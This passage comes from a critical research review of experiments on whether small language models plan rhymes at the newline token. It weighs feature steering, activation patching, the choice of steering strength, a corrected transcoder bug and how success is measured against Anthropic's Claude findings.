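Jacopin then examined every feature active at the line breaks and at two places within the lines, and calculated the share that promoted words with the coming rhyme. If a model stored its rhyme at the newline token, the share should be higher there.

The share of active features that promoted the rhyme wasn't noticeably higher at the newline than in the middle of a line in any combination. In Gemma, it was zero at the newline and 0.28 per cent in the middle of a line. In Llama, it was 1.02 per cent at the newline and 2.06 per cent in the middle of a line. In the Qwen3 models, the two shares were almost equal. The newline share was higher in three of the five Qwen3 combinations, by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

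This search used one prompt for each combination. Like the feature scan, it would miss a feature that represents the sound "-out" without directly promoting words like "shout". Such sound features seem to be important in the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, and they identified these features by the text that activates them.

The search did expose a mistake in the April work. A CLT calculates which features are active from the vector that enters each MLP, but Jacopin's code had given it the vector after the MLP. Three rhyme features that appeared to be active at the final token with this input were exactly zero with the correct one. He found the error by checking whether the CLT could reconstruct the MLP's output. The reconstruction was good from the correct vector, but worse than a guess of zero from the other. The steering experiments use only what a feature writes, so the mistake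 hadn't affected them and they couldn't have revealed it.

### How much the choice of feature and strength matters

The Claude experiments had no published strength, so Jacopin tested eight and found that no single one suited all the models. The best value was 25 for the main Gemma and Llama combinations, 5 for one of the Qwen3 1.7B combinations and 1 for one of the Qwen3 0.6B combinations, where higher strengths worked less well. The April paper had used 10 for nearly everything. A researcher who tests only one strength could miss a real effect.

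The choice of which feature to inject mattered even more. With one combination of transcoder and rhyme on Qwen3 0.6B, Jacopin made the target word 3.5 times as likely by injecting the strongest feature from its rhyme group, and 33,860 times as likely by injecting the feature whose output was most similar to the word itself. With another transcoder and another rhyme, the group feature worked three times as well as the word feature, so picking the most specific feature isn't a reliable rule either.

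The contribution of suppression was just as inconsistent. When he injected without suppressing, the effect was 96 per cent of its full size in one combination, one third in another and one fourteenth in another.

Multiples like 33,860 are also easy to misread. That word reached a probability of only 0.009, because it had started out almost impossible. Another combination raised a word's probability 157-fold, to less than one in 200,000. Even a random feature can raise common words such as "that" and "myself" to 10 to 200 times a tiny starting probability. Before running his random controls, Jacopin had set a tenfold increase as their limit. Many of them exceeded it on these common words, so he replaced it with a limit on the probability itself. He now recommends reporting the probability, the baseline, and what the model writes.

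### Steering at the newline and letting the model write the line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme word gives the model no line to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a version closer to the best of the Claude experiments. He ended the prompt at the newline token after the third line, intervened there, and let the model write the whole fourth line.

If the newline token held a plan that the injection could replace, the new word should appear at the end of the line, as "green" did in "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In Gemma it appeared at the beginning. With "around" injected and the "-out" features suppressed, the model's most likely line was "Around the town, she went about." The line starts with the injected word and then rhymes with the third line, as it would have done anyway. (It does so by repeating "about", which hardly counts as good verse.)

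Jacopin collected 8,640 lines under four conditions. The table compares the lines he got without steering and with both suppression and injection.

| Model | CLT features | Lines per condition | Steered lines opening with the injected word | Lines ending in the injected rhyme, unsteered | Lines ending in the injected rhyme, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
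| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 million | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Small development version | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The only rise large enough to consider is in the first row, from 21 to 38, and it comes mostly from the way Jacopin counted. A line that opens with "Around" and ends with "around" counts as a success, although the injection has only inserted a word. If lines that end on the injected word are excluded, the counts are 17 without steering and 23 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

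He also applied stricter rules that exclude any line containing "around", and the rhyme count fell from 17 without steering to zero with steering. He interprets this to mean that steering removed genuine rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That conclusion is too strong, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around" and are excluded regardless of how they end. The other 17 steered lines are too few to show a fall.

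The steered lines weren't gibberish, so the injection didn't simply break the models. Repetition hardly changed in Gemma or Llama, and the original "-out" rhyme still appeared in 188 of 720 Gemma lines, compared with 220 without steering. With this many lines, Jacopin could have detected a new rhyme if it had appeared in as few as one to six per cent of them, depending on the combination, which is far below the 70 per cent reported for Claude.

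Still, the test is better evidence about the injected features than about the models. A feature that makes a model say "around" should do so immediately, and at the end of the prompt it did. The same could happen in a model that plans every rhyme, if the feature injected at its newline token were a "say rabbit" feature instead of the one for a planned rabbit. The Qwen3 row adds little evidence, because the injection there didn't affect even the next word. In the row with 2.5 million features, the injected feature was the one in Gemma's last layer, so its effect couldn't have reached the end of the line.

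A fairer repetition would inject features that are active when Gemma reads "around" in ordinary text, choosing them from layers low enough for attention to carry their output forward. It would be closer to the original test, and a failure would be much more informative.

### Replacing the newline vector in Gemma

Activation patching avoids these problems because the researcher doesn't have to find a feature or choose a strength. Jacopin used it on Gemma 2 2B with pairs of prompts that are identical except that their third lines end in words with different rhymes. He took the vector at the newline token from one prompt, put it in the same place in the other, and let the model write the fourth line. In the main version, he did this in every layer at once.

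The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 without, a difference that isn't statistically significant. When one layer was patched at a time, it appeared in 10. The original rhyme was unaffected, appearing in 384 lines with patching and 357 without.

Gemma rhymed with the third line in only 28 per cent of cases before patching. If it took its rhyme entirely from the newline token, patching should have changed the rhyme in roughly the same share, about 350 lines. Jacopin could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent, or 18 lines, but detected no effect. So the newline token doesn't determine the rhyme in this model, and it has at most a very small influence on it while the rest of the prompt stays the same.

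The vectors did differ between the two prompts, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline token contains some information about how the third line ended. The patch also had a small effect on the start of the fourth line, which opened with the last word of the other prompt's third line in 33 cases, compared with 4 without patching. Gemma seems to use the information stored at the newline to choose the next word but not the rhyme.

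Jacopin's controls make a technical fault unlikely. Replacing a vector with itself changed nothing, and neither did a patch in the middle of the third line, where the two prompts are still identical. An earlier version of the code had failed the second test, which revealed a bug. When he took the vector from a line that ended in a different word with the same rhyme, the number of rhyming lines fell from 136 to 114 out of 420, a difference that may be due to chance.

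He could run the patching test only on Gemma, because Llama rhymed in at most 8 per cent of lines on this kind of prompt, too rarely for a change of rhyme to show up. The 1,260 Gemma lines come from just seven arrangements of prompts, each sampled 180 times. They are enough to establish what happens on those prompts, but a larger set of poems would be a better test of the model in general.

### Scale, hidden plans or improvisation

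Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference between these models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Planning at the newline may require a larger model. The small models may have plans that his tools can't detect. Or they may improvise, choosing each rhyme only when they have to write it.

Scale is a reasonable explanation, but Jacopin's data can't test it. His injections had a larger relative effect in Qwen3 0.6B than in Qwen3 1.7B, though the resulting probabilities were negligible in both. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than his models, but Anthropic hasn't published its size. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability increases with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, scale alone doesn't produce a plan at the line break, since Ma and Rui found that patching the newline token had no effect in a 70-billion-parameter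 Llama model.

He thinks the patching result counts against hidden plans, because patching would have transferred a plan whether or not a transcoder had a feature for it. This is right for a plan at the newline token, but a plan can also be elsewhere, most obviously at the last word of the third line, which the patch did not change.

That also limits what the patching result can show about improvisation. The null result would be the same whether the model used the sound of "about" at every token of the fourth line or only at the final word.

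The patching results from Ma and Rui show that a model can rhyme well even if its newline token has no effect on the rhyme. Gemma 3 12B, for example, usually switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the last word, but never when they replaced the newline vector. *What's the plan?* found that models with as few as one billion parameters write lines whose earlier words favour the right rhyme family, which would be surprising if none of them used the rhyme until the end of the line.

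The "crunchy habit" line that Nainani and colleagues examined provides some independent evidence that Gemma 2 2B improvises, though they were looking for a planned word, not a sound.

An earlier version of the September paper presented improvisation as a finding, and reviewers objected that the evidence didn't support it. Jacopin now says only that he did not recover a plan at the newline token, and calls improvisation the simplest account of his results. Simplicity isn't a strong argument here, because reading the sound from the last word throughout the line is hardly more complicated than reading it once at the end.

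A researcher could distinguish the two by blocking attention to "about" from every token of the fourth line except the last, from which the model predicts the rhyme word. The newline token would need the same restriction, in case it passes the sound on. If Gemma improvises, its lines should start the same way as before and rhyme just as often. If it uses the sound while it writes, the earlier words should change, and the rhymes might become rarer or more forced.

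### Repeating the steering experiments on three models

Jacopin also reran part of *What’s the plan?* on 3 of its 23 models, using the same kind of steering vector and the same multiplier, 1.5. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60 to 30 per cent. He regards this as reproducing the main result.

Jacopin's replication reproduces only part of the result in *What's the plan?*. The important finding in that paper was that steered lines ended in the new rhyme, often about as frequently as unsteered lines ended in the old one. A fall in the rhyme rate shows that the vector interferes with rhyming, which many disturbances could do. Six lines account for the whole drop, which implies a sample of only 20. Jacopin also always steered at about four fifths of the model's depth, whereas the original researchers picked the layer and token with the largest effect, and steering at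 the last word typically worked in lower layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of vector raised the rhyme rate by 20 percentage points at a multiplier of 1. Jacopin concludes that the direction of the effect depends on the model family. But the samples were small and the layer was fixed, so the direction may also depend on details he didn't vary.

His other objection is that a multiplier of 1.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every model. The average difference had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier adds a far longer vector in Gemma. This matters if the vectors are long compared with the residual stream they change, but models also differ in the typical length of their residual streams. In each model, a multiplier of 1 moves a line by the distance between the average line with one rhyme and the average line with the other,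 which makes it a natural unit for comparing models. Dividing the length of the added vector by the length of the residual stream at the same token would show whether Gemma was steered more strongly.

### What should count as a success

In the whole-line test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word appeared in 703 of 720 lines, or 98 per cent. By that measure, the model would look easier to steer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its success rate is close to zero if the word has to end the line and change the rhyme. The April paper described Anthropic's 70 per cent as the share of lines in which the injected word appeared, though Anthropic had counted lines that ended with it.

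Jacopin advises checking whether the inserted word could satisfy the success measure by itself, and repeating the count without such cases. For the experiments on Claude, this would mean checking how often "green" or "rabbit" also appeared early in the line. None of the published examples opens with the injected word, so the problem is probably small in those experiments. Anthropic could settle the question without releasing the model by publishing the remaining lines, the strength of the injections and the results of a random control.
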